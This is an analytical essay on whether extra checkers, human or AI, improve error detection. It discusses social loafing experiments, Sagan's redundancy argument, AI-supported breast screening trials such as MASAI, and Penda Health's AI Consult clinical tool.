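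These results don't give a strong reason to prefer blinded or open checking. In the last quarter of the images, the combined checkers found 70% of targets in the blinded version and 67% in the open one, which used different participants. Cymek also cites a Dutch study of mammogram reading in which blinded readers found slightly more cancers but also raised slightly more false alarms. The case for blinding is stronger when the first checker is very reliable and the second has other work waiting, because open checking clearly led to loafing under those conditions.

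### Looking without seeing

Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, replaced the human partner with a robot. They asked 42 students to find scratches, cracked components and soldering faults in 320 images of circuit boards. Some worked alone. The others received boards that a robotic arm appeared to have inspected, with defects marked in red. The researchers had scripted these marks to cover every defect in the first three-quarters of the images and miss five in the last quarter.

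People working with the robot found 3.3 of those five defects on average, while people working alone found 4.2. Yet both groups uncovered roughly 90% of each board and spent the same time on it. They also gave similar ratings of their effort and sense of responsibility. Cymek and colleagues suggest that the students with a robot partner kept moving the mouse across the board but paid less attention to what it uncovered. Onnasch told Euronews that it is easy to track where people are looking but much harder to tell whether they are processing what they see.

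If this is right, the records organisations usually keep are poor measures of attention. The difference showed up only in the planted misses here, and the time a file stayed open, the pages a reviewer scrolled through and the boxes they ticked would all have looked normal.

The evidence is thin, however. The reported p-value of 0.029 appears to come from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.07, above the usual 0.05 threshold. Loafing is also not the only possible cause. People working alone encountered 24 defects in every 80 images, while people working with the robot had gone through 240 images without encountering an unmarked one. They may have missed the five that followed because unmarked defects had become rare, just as baggage screeners miss more targets when targets are rare.

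The Berlin experiments share other limits. Most participants were students or came from a university pool, they did unfamiliar tasks for an hour or two, and a missed target harmed nobody. Professional pride and legal liability might make a radiologist loaf less. But people in a laboratory know they are being studied, which tends to reduce loafing, so Cymek and colleagues expect larger effects in workplaces.

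### Whether an extra checker can reduce safety

Scott Sagan went further in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warning that more guards could make a nuclear site less secure. He was writing when the United States was adding guards at nuclear sites after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The design researcher Don Norman summarises three reasons in *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004). The first is that a single cause can defeat every layer of security at once, an extreme case of correlated errors. The second is shirking, Sagan's term for social loafing. The third is overcompensation, in which people take more risks because they believe the system has become safer.

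Sagan's simple model of shirking assumes that one guard working alone is 75% effective and that each added guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn (2004) replied in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* that the result depends heavily on this assumption. The result is very different if each added guard instead multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85 or 0.95. The table gives the chance that at least one guard succeeds.

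| Guards | Lose 15 points each | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Bunn noted that there was no public data on how strong the effect is, and that it could work in the opposite direction. For example, guards who expect to be hopelessly outnumbered may flee, while a larger force may stand and fight.

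The Berlin experiments supply some of the missing data, at least for pairs. Sagan's model has each person's effectiveness fall from 75% to 60% when a partner arrives, a drop of a fifth. In the simulated chemical plant, checking and catches fell by about a quarter, so the assumed shirking was not exaggerated for that kind of task. But a pair can absorb a lot of loafing before it does worse than one person. If someone working alone catches a share p of errors, and the two partners' misses are independent, the pair falls behind only when each partner's share drops below:

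1 − √(1 − p)

If someone catches 75% alone, working in a pair stops helping when each partner's catch rate falls to 50%, a drop of a third. For someone who catches 40% alone, as in the letter search, the rate would have to fall by 44%. A smaller drop is enough if the partners tend to miss the same items.

None of these Berlin experiments found that a pair did worse than one person. They support the weaker claim that loafing can cancel the benefit of a second checker. The experiments tested only pairs, so it remains open whether a third or fourth checker could make things worse, as in Sagan's model. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a growing guard force and found support for two of Sagan's three mechanisms, but a simulation can only show what follows from the behaviour it assumes.

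NASA's Genesis spacecraft crashed in 2004, apparently because switches were installed upside down, although more than 100 people had taken part in reviews. Norman suspects that fewer reviewers would have had a better chance of catching the fault. Norman may be right, but a hundred diligent reviewers could also miss a fault if they all worked from the same wrong drawing.

### Taking less care because a check will follow

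In a review chain, overcompensation would mean that authors write carelessly because they expect a reviewer to fix their mistakes. The Berlin results show little sign of this. First checkers who knew a second checker would follow did not search less than people working alone, and they seemed to search more when the second checker could see their marks.

Professional tennis offers a test outside the laboratory. From 2006, players could challenge a line call, and the Hawk-Eye camera system would uphold or publicly overturn it. Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024), in *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, reconstructed the officials' original calls in 698 matches, 109 of them played before challenges began. For balls landing within 100 mm of a line, the error rate was 1.1 percentage points lower with Hawk-Eye review, a difference that could be chance. It is therefore unlikely that officials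 became much less careful once their calls could be reviewed.

The kind of error did change, though a measure of overall accuracy alone would have missed it. The share of balls landing just out that officials wrongly called in rose by 8.6 percentage points, while the share landing just in that they wrongly called out fell by 4.1 points. Officials under review seem to have avoided wrong "out" calls, probably because those were more awkward to have corrected. A wrong "out" call stops play, so reversing it forces the umpire to decide whether to replay the point, which invites an argument.

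Baseball umpires have worked under a similar review system since the 2026 season. Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic*, analysed 4.1 million pitches from 2015 to 2026. Umpires' calls moved towards the automated strike zone, while their consistency mostly continued its earlier trend. After a call was overturned, umpires adjusted similar calls for a while, but the change did not reliably last into the next game. The league also redefined the strike zone in 2026, so the review system may not explain the whole shift.

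In both sports, officials are corrected by name in front of a crowd, which gives them a reason to take care. An author has no such reason when an AI system quietly fixes their mistakes. Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) come closer to that situation in *When an AI Judges Your Work*. They paid 208 online workers to write captions for 20 images and told each worker that either ChatGPT or a human would judge the captions and decide on bonuses.

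Workers with an AI judge spent 85 seconds on each caption and wrote 251 characters, compared with 94 seconds and 229 characters for workers with a human judge. They pasted in text for 20% of captions, compared with 10% for the other group, and the extra pasting accounts for the time saved. With length held constant, both ChatGPT and human graders rated the captions written for the AI judge lower, by 0.12 to 0.21 standard deviations. Without that adjustment, the human graders slightly preferred them. The loss of quality is small and depends on how it is measured. The AI system only graded the work, so the experiment does not show how people write when they expect a machine to correct their errors before anyone sees them.

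### Working with an AI partner

Experiments with AI partners have so far given mixed results, partly because they measure different things. *Idle Minds*, a series of experiments on human–AI teams, found that the effect on loafing varied with the circumstances. *Generative AI as a Teammate* (Matussek, Wendland and Hendriks, 2026) concluded from a brainstorming task that AI does not necessarily make people disengage, but the study had only 28 participants in seven groups.

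An AI partner can also make people feel more responsible. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), 302 people considered a case of discrimination in a bank's loan processing. Those teamed with an AI system rated their own responsibility at 48 out of 100, compared with 41 for those teamed with a person. But feeling responsible doesn't guarantee careful checking, since the students with the robot partner also said they felt responsible.

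More effort does not always help. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), people made more control movements with an AI teammate than with human ones, apparently to compensate for its weaknesses. The extra movements disrupted coordination, and the team did worse. That harm is specific to tasks where partners act at the same time, so a reviewer who reads more closely to compensate for a weak AI drafter does not disrupt anyone's work.

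Some apparent loafing may have little to do with being in a team. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, as a reviewer of AI-written drafts containing company financial figures. In one test, 30% of the drafts had an error, but the researchers told the model that only 3% did. It then made 7.2 fewer lookups on average. This shows that a checker can cut back simply because it expects to find fewer errors, with no drop in motivation, though it is not evidence about people. If people cut back because they sincerely believe the drafts are sound, individual feedback may do little to change that.

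Interviews in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) suggest that people check an AI system's work less when it has been reliable or when the work seems unimportant. One participant examined an AI system's work at first but stopped after it had done well for a while: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Others knowingly skipped checks on work they considered unimportant. Another participant became more careful again after an AI system cited an article that did not exist.

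## AI as a second reader or a sorter of cases in breast screening

Breast screening offers stronger evidence on AI in review chains than almost any other field. Most European programmes have two people read each mammogram, so researchers can have an AI system do one of the readings and compare the results with those of the usual two readers. Programmes also screen enough women to measure rare outcomes. Between April 2021 and December 2022, 106,106 women came for screening at four Swedish sites, and 172 declined to join a trial of AI-supported reading.

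Missed cancers are also diagnosed eventually, and cancer registries record them. A cancer diagnosed between a clear screen and the next screen is called an interval cancer. Contract review has no similar register of the clauses that lawyers overlook.

Even with two readers, the German screening programme detected only about 70% to 72% of cancers between 2011 and 2016, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (2026).

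An interval cancer is not always a reader's mistake, because some tumours are invisible at screening or grow quickly afterwards. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* (2026), radiologists re-examined the screening images of 46 women with interval cancers. They judged that eight of the cancers (17%) were plain misses, 19 had shown faint signs and 19 had shown none. The number of interval cancers therefore overstates how many cancers a screening process missed. The number still works well for comparing two randomly chosen groups of women, since invisible cancers should be about equally common in both.

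### The MASAI trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI), in southwest Sweden, was the first randomised trial of AI in breast screening. After each woman's images were taken, software randomly assigned her to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. Of the 105,934 women randomised, the analysis included 53,043 in the AI group and 52,872 in the double-reading group.

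*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure in which an AI system called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, calibrated so that about a tenth of examinations would fall at each score. The score determined how many radiologists read the images and whether the system showed them marks around suspicious areas.

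| Risk score | Radiologists | Marks on the image |
|---|---|---|
| 1–7 (low) | One | None |
| 8–9 (intermediate) | One | Available after the first look |
| 10 (high) | Two | Available after the first look |

Readers could see the score from the start but were to switch on the marks only at the end of their own reading. They were also to recall any woman in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was obviously false. A reader who was unsure could refer a case to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists decided together. Before each session, the radiologists rolled a die to decide which group's images to read.

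Hernström and colleagues deliberately showed readers the score, hoping they would look harder where cancer was more likely and raise fewer false alarms where it was rare. Showing the score could counteract the tendency to overlook rare targets, but it could also make readers less careful when the system had scored a cancer as low-risk.

The 7.2% of examinations that scored 10 went to two readers. The AI group needed 61,248 readings, 44% fewer than the comparison group's 109,692. These totals appear to include readings at consensus meetings. Such meetings were about equally common in the two groups (3.8% and 3.7% of women), so the reduction did not create extra work for radiologists at that later stage.

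Screening also detected more cancers in the AI group than in the comparison group (338 and 262, or 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000 women), while the number of false alarms hardly differed (772 and 765). The gain had been smaller in an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) gives the interim rates as 6.1 and 5.1 per 1,000, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Hernström and colleagues suggest that readers may have learned to work with the system and come to trust it more as they saw the results of follow-up tests.

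Despite the instruction about the top 1%, the readers recalled only 38.9% of the women in that group.

Most women in the AI group had one reader instead of two, so the main question was whether that group would later have more interval cancers. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported the answer in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (The Lancet, January 2026).

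| | AI-supported | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The ratio of the two interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18.

### What the result does and does not establish

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin the researchers set in advance. This design makes sense when the new method has some other advantage, which here was less reading. The margin was 20%, so AI-supported screening would pass if the whole confidence interval for the ratio lay below 1.20. The upper end was 1.18, so it passed narrowly.

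A 20% increase on 1.76 per 1,000 would mean about 35 more interval cancers for every 100,000 women screened. In The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, the confidence interval for the absolute difference runs from 28 more interval cancers per 100,000 women to 70 fewer. A screening programme has to decide whether 44% less reading justifies a possible 28 more, because that is not a statistical question.

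The trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), which reproduces The Lancet's press text, opens by claiming that AI-supported screening cuts diagnoses in the following years by 12%. But the confidence interval includes no difference, and a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 41% of the time if the two methods were equally good. An expert panel treats the reduction as non-significant in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026). The AI group also had fewer large interval cancers (38 against 48) and fewer of the more aggressive types (43 against 59), but Gommers and colleagues present these counts as descriptive only.

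The gain in sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.031). Sensitivity here means the share of all known cancers that screening found, which was 338 of 420 (80.5%) in the AI group and 262 of 355 (73.8%) in the comparison group. Finding more cancers at screening raises this figure even if no interval cancer is prevented. If the AI group had had 93 interval cancers, as the comparison group did, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%. Most of the improvement comes from the extra cancers found at screening, and the rest from the smaller number of interval cancers.

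The AI group had 76 more cancers detected at screening but only 11 fewer afterwards. If the two groups started with about the same number of cancers, most of the extra ones would not have caused symptoms within two years. Finding them early may spare women harsher treatment later. But some might never have caused harm, in which case they were overdiagnosed and treated unnecessarily.

The types of cancer are mostly reassuring on this point. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, mainly small tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes. The other 23 were in situ cancers, abnormal cells that have not spread into surrounding tissue and may never do so. The AI group and the comparison group each had three of the lowest-grade in situ cancers in the milk ducts. If the extra detection is useful, the AI group should have fewer cancers, and fewer advanced ones, at its next round of screening.

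MASAI tested the triage, the scores, the marks and the instruction to recall the top 1% together, so its results do not show how much each contributed. At least one radiologist read every woman's images, so the trial provides no evidence for clearing women automatically. It took place in one country with one AI system and one make of X-ray machine, and most of the 16 radiologists were highly experienced. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026), a review of the field, lists a randomised trial in a second health system among its priorities.

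### Germany's nationwide study

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) analysed the routine screening of 461,818 women at 12 sites in Germany. In the German programme, two radiologists independently read each woman's images, and a consensus conference discusses every case that either finds suspicious. During the study, radiologists could choose for each examination between their usual software and a viewer with AI from the German company Vara. The AI group consisted of the 260,739 women for whom at least one of the two radiologists used the AI viewer.

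The viewer tagged the least suspicious 57% of examinations as normal in the radiologist's worklist. For the most suspicious 1.5%, it provided what the company calls a safety net. The radiologist first read the images unaided, and an alert appeared only if they judged the examination clear. The alert showed the suspicious area and prompted them to reconsider, and they could accept or reject it. This order limits automation bias, the tendency to go along with a machine's output, because the radiologist has already formed an opinion.

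In the AI group, 3,959 examinations were suspicious enough for the safety net. Radiologists had already flagged many of these themselves, so the alert appeared for only 2,233. They accepted 1,077 of the alerts, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. About 38% of those recalls found cancer, compared with 15% of recalls in the study as a whole. Eisemann and colleagues write that the 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed, though the second radiologist might have flagged some of these women anyway. Longer follow-up is needed to determine how many of the 1,156 examinations with rejected alerts involved cancer.

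Overall, Eisemann and colleagues estimated that screening detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The recall rate was slightly lower with AI, at 37.4 per 1,000 women compared with 38.3 without.

These estimates rely on a large statistical correction. Radiologists could see the "normal" tag in the worklist before they chose which software to use. Some read all the examinations tagged normal in the AI viewer, then switched to their usual software for the rest. They did this because the AI viewer could not enlarge all four images at once for part of the study, and because consensus conferences ran more smoothly when everyone had used the same program. This gave the AI group a disproportionate share of women who were unlikely to have cancer.

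Eisemann and colleagues learned of this while collecting data and had to change their analysis plan. They estimated how likely each examination was to be in the AI group, given which radiologists read it and whether it had a "normal" tag. They gave the most weight to examinations that were about equally likely to be in either group.

| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected, raw | 6.4 | 6.0 |
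| Cancers detected, corrected | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, raw | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, corrected | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The correction more than doubled the estimated gain in detection and changed the estimated recall rate from higher to slightly lower. It held up in several checks, including a placebo analysis that found an effect of only 0.8% where there should have been none. But this kind of correction can't rule out that radiologists also chose cases based on something the data did not capture. MASAI avoided this problem by assigning women at random.

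The mix of cancers detected is also less reassuring than in MASAI. Detection of in situ cancers in the milk ducts rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women, while the rise in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2, could be due to chance. The study has not yet reported interval cancers, so it cannot show whether the extra detection prevented any of them. Some of the researchers work for Vara.

Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if all examinations tagged normal had been cleared without a person looking at them. Detection would have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and recalls would have fallen by 15%. Radiologists in the AI group recalled 1,905 women whose examinations were tagged normal, and 20 of those women had cancer. A programme would have to decide whether sparing 1,885 healthy women a recall justifies missing 20 cancers.

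### Comparing the second reader with triage

MASAI and the German study used AI in different ways, so the difference between their results is weak evidence of which way is better. The meta-analysis by Sossavi and colleagues grouped 13 studies, covering about 1.03 million examinations, by the role of the AI system. In the table, a ratio above 1 means more cancers found or more recalls with AI than without it, and 95% confidence intervals are in brackets.

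| Role of the AI system | Cancers detected | Women recalled | Initial readings | Arbitrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 1.02 (0.98–1.07) | 0.89 (0.82–0.96) | 19% to 70% fewer | Unchanged or fewer, where reported |
| Independent second reader | 0.98 (0.92–1.05) | 1.12 (0.90–1.39) | 23% to 50% fewer | From 21% fewer to 305% more |
| Marks during reading | 1.31 (0.90–1.91) | 0.97 (0.72–1.31) | Unchanged | Unchanged, where reported |

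Neither triage nor an AI second reader clearly changed the number of cancers that screening found. The two differed mainly in how much work disagreements between readers created. An AI second reader assesses every woman's examination, and since very few women have cancer, most of its disagreements with the human reader concern healthy women. Triage produces fewer disagreements because many examinations get only one verdict or none.

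Arbitration keeps recalls down when AI acts as a second reader. In one German simulation without arbitration, every woman flagged by either the radiologist or the AI system was recalled. Recalls rose by 90%, from 2,390 to 4,551, and the number of cancers stayed at 115.

The comparison favours triage, but it is weaker than the number of examinations suggests. Nine of the 13 studies were simulations that applied an AI system to old mammograms. In a simulation, nobody follows up a woman whom only the AI system flagged, and researchers have to guess the outcome of arbitration from the human readers' original decisions. The triage studies also set their thresholds to preserve the programme's existing sensitivity, so it is unsurprising that detection stayed level. The literature search ended in January 2024, so it includes only the interim results of MASAI.

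AI can reduce arbitration in live use. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study of 55,581 women, one radiologist plus AI found 261 cancers, compared with 250 for two radiologists, with 21% fewer arbitrations. Whether AI increases or reduces arbitration therefore depends on how the programme sets the threshold and which cases it already arbitrates.

The British EDITH trial will test AI as both a second reader and a sorter of cases in live screening. Its registry entry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer in the UK breast screening programme* (2025), sets out three groups: standard double reading, AI in place of the second reader, and AI triage to one or two readers. Each centre will use all three, switching between them by clinic day, with an AI product assigned at random. Under triage, examinations with a very high score will always go to arbitration.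 The researchers will look for at least one extra cancer and no more than two extra recalls per 1,000 women. They will also count arbitrations. The first analysis will come before interval cancers are known.

### What arbitrators do with the AI system's verdict

Most simulations assume that arbitrators would decide as they did before AI arrived. Warren and colleagues tested this assumption by having real arbitrators judge the cases. Google made the AI system, trained the readers to use it, and employs several of the study's authors. The UK's National Institute for Health and Care Research, a public body, funded the study.

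The researchers took the records of 50,000 women from two London screening centres, mostly from 2016, and excluded those whose images the AI system could not process. For the remaining 45,602, they kept the first reader's original decision and replaced the second reader's with the AI system's. Then 22 readers, working in pairs, arbitrated the cases that each centre's rules would have sent to arbitration. They could consult the woman's earlier mammograms, the first reader's notes and the boxes drawn by the AI system. The readers also repeated the arbitration of cases from the original human pairs, so that both arrangements went through the same process. Their decisions did not affect anyone's care.

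Because the mammograms were old, Warren and colleagues knew which women were diagnosed with cancer in the 39 months after screening. The table shows the share of each group of cancers that the chain flagged. Before arbitration, a cancer counted as flagged if either reader flagged it.

| | Two people, before | Two people, after | Person and AI, before | Person and AI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
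| Cancers found at the original screening (352) | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Interval cancers (136) | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Cancers found at the next screening (235) | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
| Specificity | 91.3% | 96.5% | 88.2% | 96.8% |

The 100% in the first row follows from the design, since screening could only have found those cancers if at least one of the original readers had flagged them. The next two rows show whether AI could lead to earlier diagnosis. Before arbitration, the chain with AI flagged 124 of the 371 later cancers, and the two human readers flagged 51. After arbitration, the figures were 31 and 21, so the AI chain's lead fell from 73 women to ten.

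Sensitivity after arbitration was 49.2% with AI as the second reader and 48.0% with two human readers. These figures look low because they count all the cancers found later, many of which nobody could have seen at the time of screening. Reading with AI was non-inferior to reading by two people, within the study's margin of five percentage points for both sensitivity and specificity. But replacing the second reader with AI did not clearly lead to earlier diagnoses, even though the system had flagged many of the cancers early.

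The arbitrators overruled 93 recalls in which the AI system had correctly flagged a woman with cancer. Of these cancers, 13 were found at the original screening, 28 were interval cancers and 52 appeared at the next screening. Warren and colleagues knew the exact location of the cancer in 84 cases. In 36 of them, the system had marked the wrong place. Arbitrators who saw nothing wrong at the marked spot in those cases were right about the mark, even though the woman had cancer.

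In another 20 cases the system had marked the cancer but also drawn boxes elsewhere, and in four it had found one of several cancers. The false boxes may have made the true one less convincing. Cases in which the arbitrators dismissed a cancer averaged 1.27 false boxes, compared with 0.52 among all women with cancer. In the remaining 24 cases, the system marked only the cancer, and the arbitrators still dismissed it.

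Earlier mammograms probably explain some of these decisions. The arbitrators, unlike the system, could see whether a suspicious area had changed in three years, and an unchanged area would look harmless. Earlier images were available for 75% of the overruled cancers, compared with 51% of all AI cases that went to arbitration. When arbitrators had these images, they said the images had changed their decision in about two-thirds of the overruled cases. That was only slightly more often than in other cases, so the earlier images cannot be the whole explanation.

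The system also drew its boxes without a score or a reason, so arbitrators could not tell from the boxes alone whether an area had barely passed the threshold or been rated highly suspicious. Only one of the 22 readers had used AI before. In a survey after the study, 15 of the 21 who replied said that they "somewhat trusted" the system, the second-lowest of five options. Twelve complained that it flagged too many calcifications, small calcium deposits that are often harmless.

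The arbitrators had good reason to be sceptical of the AI system's recalls. The system also sent 3,124 women without cancer to arbitration, and the arbitrators correctly overruled it for 2,307 of them (74%). Of all 2,400 women whose AI recalls they rejected, 93 had cancer, or one in 26. Among the women finally recalled by the chain with AI, one in five had cancer. Accepting every AI recall would therefore have meant many more tests for each additional cancer found, and those tests might still have missed some of the 93 cancers.

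To do better, arbitrators would need a way to tell the 93 from the 2,307. Warren and colleagues suggest showing a confidence value for each box, naming the kind of abnormality detected, and including earlier mammograms in the system's analysis. They also suggest telling readers how cases turned out. The MASAI radiologists had some of this, since they saw a risk score and learned the results for the women they recalled. That may be one reason AI raised detection in MASAI but not in London, though the two studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

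### How much staff time AI saves

In the study by Warren and colleagues, replacing the second reader with AI halved the number of human readings, from 91,204 to 45,602. The reduction was 46% after including women whose images the system could not process, since they would still need two readers. Arbitrations rose at both centres, but by very different amounts.

| | Arbitrations with two people | Arbitrations with AI | Change |
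|---|---|---|---|
| Centre 1 | 891 | 2,158 | +142% |
| Centre 2 | 2,558 | 3,125 | +22% |

Centre 1 arbitrates only disagreements. Centre 2 also arbitrates cases that both readers want to recall, so it already had far more arbitrations, and the AI system's extra flags made less difference.

Warren and colleagues assumed that an arbitration takes five times as much staff time as a single reading, and estimated a net saving of 36% for centre 1 and 44% for centre 2. Those percentages are shares of the original reading time alone. If the total also includes the arbitrations the centres were already doing, the savings are about 33% and 34%.

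The savings also depend on how long an arbitration takes. A Norwegian study by Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026), *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI in screen-reading mammograms?*, allowed one minute for a reading and five minutes for each case at a consensus meeting, with an average of 2.5 radiologists present. A consensus case therefore took 12.5 times as much radiologist time as a reading. At that ratio, the saving would be about 13% at centre 1 and 20% at centre 2.

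Hovda and colleagues asked how much of their working time breast radiologists spend reading screening mammograms. Norway's programme screened about 247,000 women in 2024. At one minute for each of two readings, that comes to roughly 8,200 hours, or 6.5 person-years. The country's 16 breast centres had 70.7 full-time radiologist posts, so screen reading took only 9% of their time. Halving the reading time would save 3.3 person-years, or about 4.5% of the radiologists' work.

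Even that is probably an overestimate, because Hovda and colleagues rounded the reading time up to a minute to avoid underestimating the work. The median reading took 25 seconds and the mean was 41 seconds. Reading is quick because most mammograms are normal. Radiologists spend much more time on women who have symptoms or have been recalled after screening, and an AI second reader does none of that work.

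AI could even add to radiologists' workload if it led to more recalls. Hovda and colleagues allow an hour of a radiologist's time for each woman recalled, so one extra recall uses up the time saved on 60 readings. Norway recalls 3.2% of the women it screens. If AI raised the rate to 5.5%, the additional assessments would take 4.6 person-years, more than the 3.3 saved on reading. On these assumptions, radiologists would break even at a recall rate of about 4.9%. If the rate fell to 2.0% instead, they would save a further 2.4 person-years.

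Neither MASAI nor the corrected German figures show an increase anywhere near that large. But the calculation leaves out the work of installing an AI system, testing it on local images and monitoring it. That work often falls to radiologists, medical physicists and IT staff who are already in short supply. Hovda and colleagues conclude that the main benefit of AI in screening may be finding more cancers, with only a modest saving in radiologists' time.

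## AI as a background check on people's work

A background checker, unlike the AI systems used in breast screening, leaves the whole job to a person and interrupts only when it finds a problem above a set severity. It prevents an error only if it detects the error in time and the person acts on the warning. The fullest evidence on both steps comes from AI Consult, the checker that Penda Health runs in its Kenyan clinics.

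### How AI Consult works

Clinicians used the first version of Penda's tool, which ran only when they pressed a button, in only about 60% of visits. The second version, introduced in January 2025, runs automatically. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) describe how it works in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*. Whenever a clinician finishes entering the main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medications and moves on, the record system sends everything entered so far to a language model. The prompt also contains a summary of clinical guidelines, details about Penda's clinics and examples of each level of severity. The model, which was OpenAI's GPT-4o in both studies of the tool, returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action.

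Green means no concerns and appears as a tick. Yellow means moderate concerns and appears as a bell, which the clinician can open or ignore. Red means a safety-critical problem and appears as a pop-up. The clinician must acknowledge the pop-up before continuing but doesn't have to change anything.

Penda needed several attempts to get the timing right. It first considered running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to reverse. A check that runs too early covers only an unfinished note. Penda added the green tick because clinicians were pausing in case an alert was coming.

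The prompt defines the threshold for each colour. Missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse, trigger a red alert because a clinician needs them to choose tests and make a diagnosis. Penda was more lenient about incomplete patient histories. The early alerts about them were reasonable, but there were so many that acting on them all would have changed how the clinics worked.

### Fewer errors on paper

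From January to April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues compared visits to clinicians who had the tool with visits to clinicians who did not, 39,849 in all. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, rated the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits. The table covers the main study period, which began in March. Its error rates are calculated from the published reductions.

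| Type of error | Visits with an error, without AI | Visits with an error, with AI | Relative reduction (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 28% | 19% | 32% (22% to 41%) |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10% (1% to 19%) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% (7% to 24%) |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% (7% to 18%) |

These ratings are a rough measure of care. When two physicians rated the same visit, they agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error (kappa of 0.22 to 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement). The physicians also based their ratings on the notes alone, and a fuller note can make the same care look better. AI Consult prompts clinicians to write more, and by the end of the study their notes were typically 600 characters long, compared with 490 for the other group. OpenAI, which makes the model, funded the study, and several of its staff were co-authors.

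AI Consult achieved little until Penda pushed clinicians to use it. In the first month, treatment errors fell by only 4%, a difference that could be due to chance. Penda also tracked the "left in red" rate, the share of visits that ended with a red alert unresolved. It could measure this in both groups because the tool ran silently for the clinicians who did not have it. At first the rate was 35% to 40% in both groups, so the alerts were changing very little.

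Penda then sped up the system, appointed enthusiastic clinicians to coach their colleagues, and sent each clinician their own rate and a comparison with their peers. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians who could see the alerts and stayed at about 40% among those who could not. Penda made several changes at once, so its results do not show which one mattered most. People in the Berlin experiments also checked more carefully when they expected individual feedback.

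Clinicians with the tool also made fewer mistakes before any alert appeared. The share of their visits in which the first check came back red fell from 45% to 35%, while the other group's rate stayed between 45% and 50%. Clinicians with the tool seem to have become more careful rather than relying on it to catch their mistakes, though some may simply have learned to write notes that passed its checks.

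A green tick was weak evidence that the work was sound. Physicians found treatment errors in 68% of the visits where the final treatment check was red, 54% where it was yellow and 34% where it was green. For tests, the colour was no use to clinicians, since the error rate was around 30% for all three.

### Better notes, but no clear change in outcomes

Agweyu and colleagues then tested AI Consult in a randomised trial at all 16 clinics, with 9,691 patients and 103 clinical officers, 52 with the tool and 51 without it. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, defined as a patient coming back with unresolved symptoms, unexpectedly needing emergency or higher-level care, or experiencing a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or an inappropriate prescription. Researchers phoned the patients on days 3 and 14, and physicians reviewed each reported event without knowing which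 group the patient was in.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The interval includes 1, which would mean no effect, so the trial did not establish a benefit.

Without the adjustment, the odds ratio is 1.08, which slightly favours working without AI. The most likely reason for the reversal is that the two groups' patients were distributed differently across clinics. The trial randomised clinicians, not patients, and the two groups of clinicians were not spread evenly across the clinics. One clinic, Zimmerman, supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group but only 9% of those in the comparison group. Another, Pipeline, supplied 2% of the AI group's patients and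 13% of the comparison group's. If treatment fails more often at the clinics where the AI group saw most of its patients, that group can look worse even if the tool helps at every clinic.

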